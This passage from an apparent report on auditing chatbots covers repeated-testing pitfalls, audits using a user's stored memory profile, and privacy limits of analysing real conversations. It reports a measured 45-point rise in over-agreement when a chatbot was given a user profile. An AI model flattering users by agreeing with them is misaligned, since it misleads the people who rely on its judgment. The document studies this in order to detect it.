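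Li also tested the common practice of running a new significance test after every reading, which raised a false alarm in 75% of the series in which nothing had changed. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 27 independent tests would produce at least one about 75% of the time. Li's method, like CUSUM, accounts for repeated checking. An auditor with a smaller budget could use a judge with downloadable weights, which no company can update remotely, and save every answer so that a new judge can rescore the old ones.

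### Audits of a user's own history

Public tests use new accounts with no history, so they cannot show how a chatbot's memory of one person changes its answers. For example, they would miss the 45-point rise in over-agreement that Jain and colleagues measured when they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a profile of the user. Auditors can add invented profiles. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used them to separate the effect of a matching user identity from the effect of a more personal conversation history. But an invented profile will not contain the details a real chatbot has stored about the café owner.

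With her consent, an auditor could test the chatbot on her history. In January, software would submit the 100 standard plans twice, with and without her memory profile, and save the answers and a copy of the profile. It would repeat this in July. If approvals rose in both conditions, the company probably changed the chatbot. If they rose only with memory, the cause could be a fuller profile or an update that gave the profile more weight. Giving July's chatbot the January profile would help show which. The provider would have to allow this and keep the test questions out of her real memory profile.

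Software could also analyse a user's past conversations, as Chu and colleagues did with four weeks of chats. They argue that tests with fixed prompts miss changes that depend on the user or on time, and that a chatbot's average behaviour in the first week may not reveal that it withdraws by the fourth. However, the model they used to label replies detected only about a third of those in which a chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere. If it misses the same share every week, the trend will still be visible, but based on fewer examples.

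Such audits expose private conversations. Participants in Jain and colleagues' study could delete any exchange, and six of the 38 did, removing only 14 queries in total. However, about 40% of the people invited had chosen not to enrol, and they may have had more to hide. Chu and colleagues received the conversations with identifying details already removed, had people read only a limited number of them, and did not publish the originals. They also used chats donated by Replika and Character.AI users. Those users chose what to share, so a trend in donated chats could reflect their choices. The café owner's chats may also describe employees and suppliers, who have not agreed to the audit.

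An audit on her own device could avoid some of these problems by sharing only weekly counts, such as how many replies contained a follow-up question. Her counts alone would reveal little about gradual change. Suppose she receives 19 replies a week, and the share with a follow-up question falls from 30% in the first week to 24% in the fourth. That fall would be less than half the standard error of the difference between the two weeks. With pooled counts from 100 such users, the same fall would be about four times the standard error.
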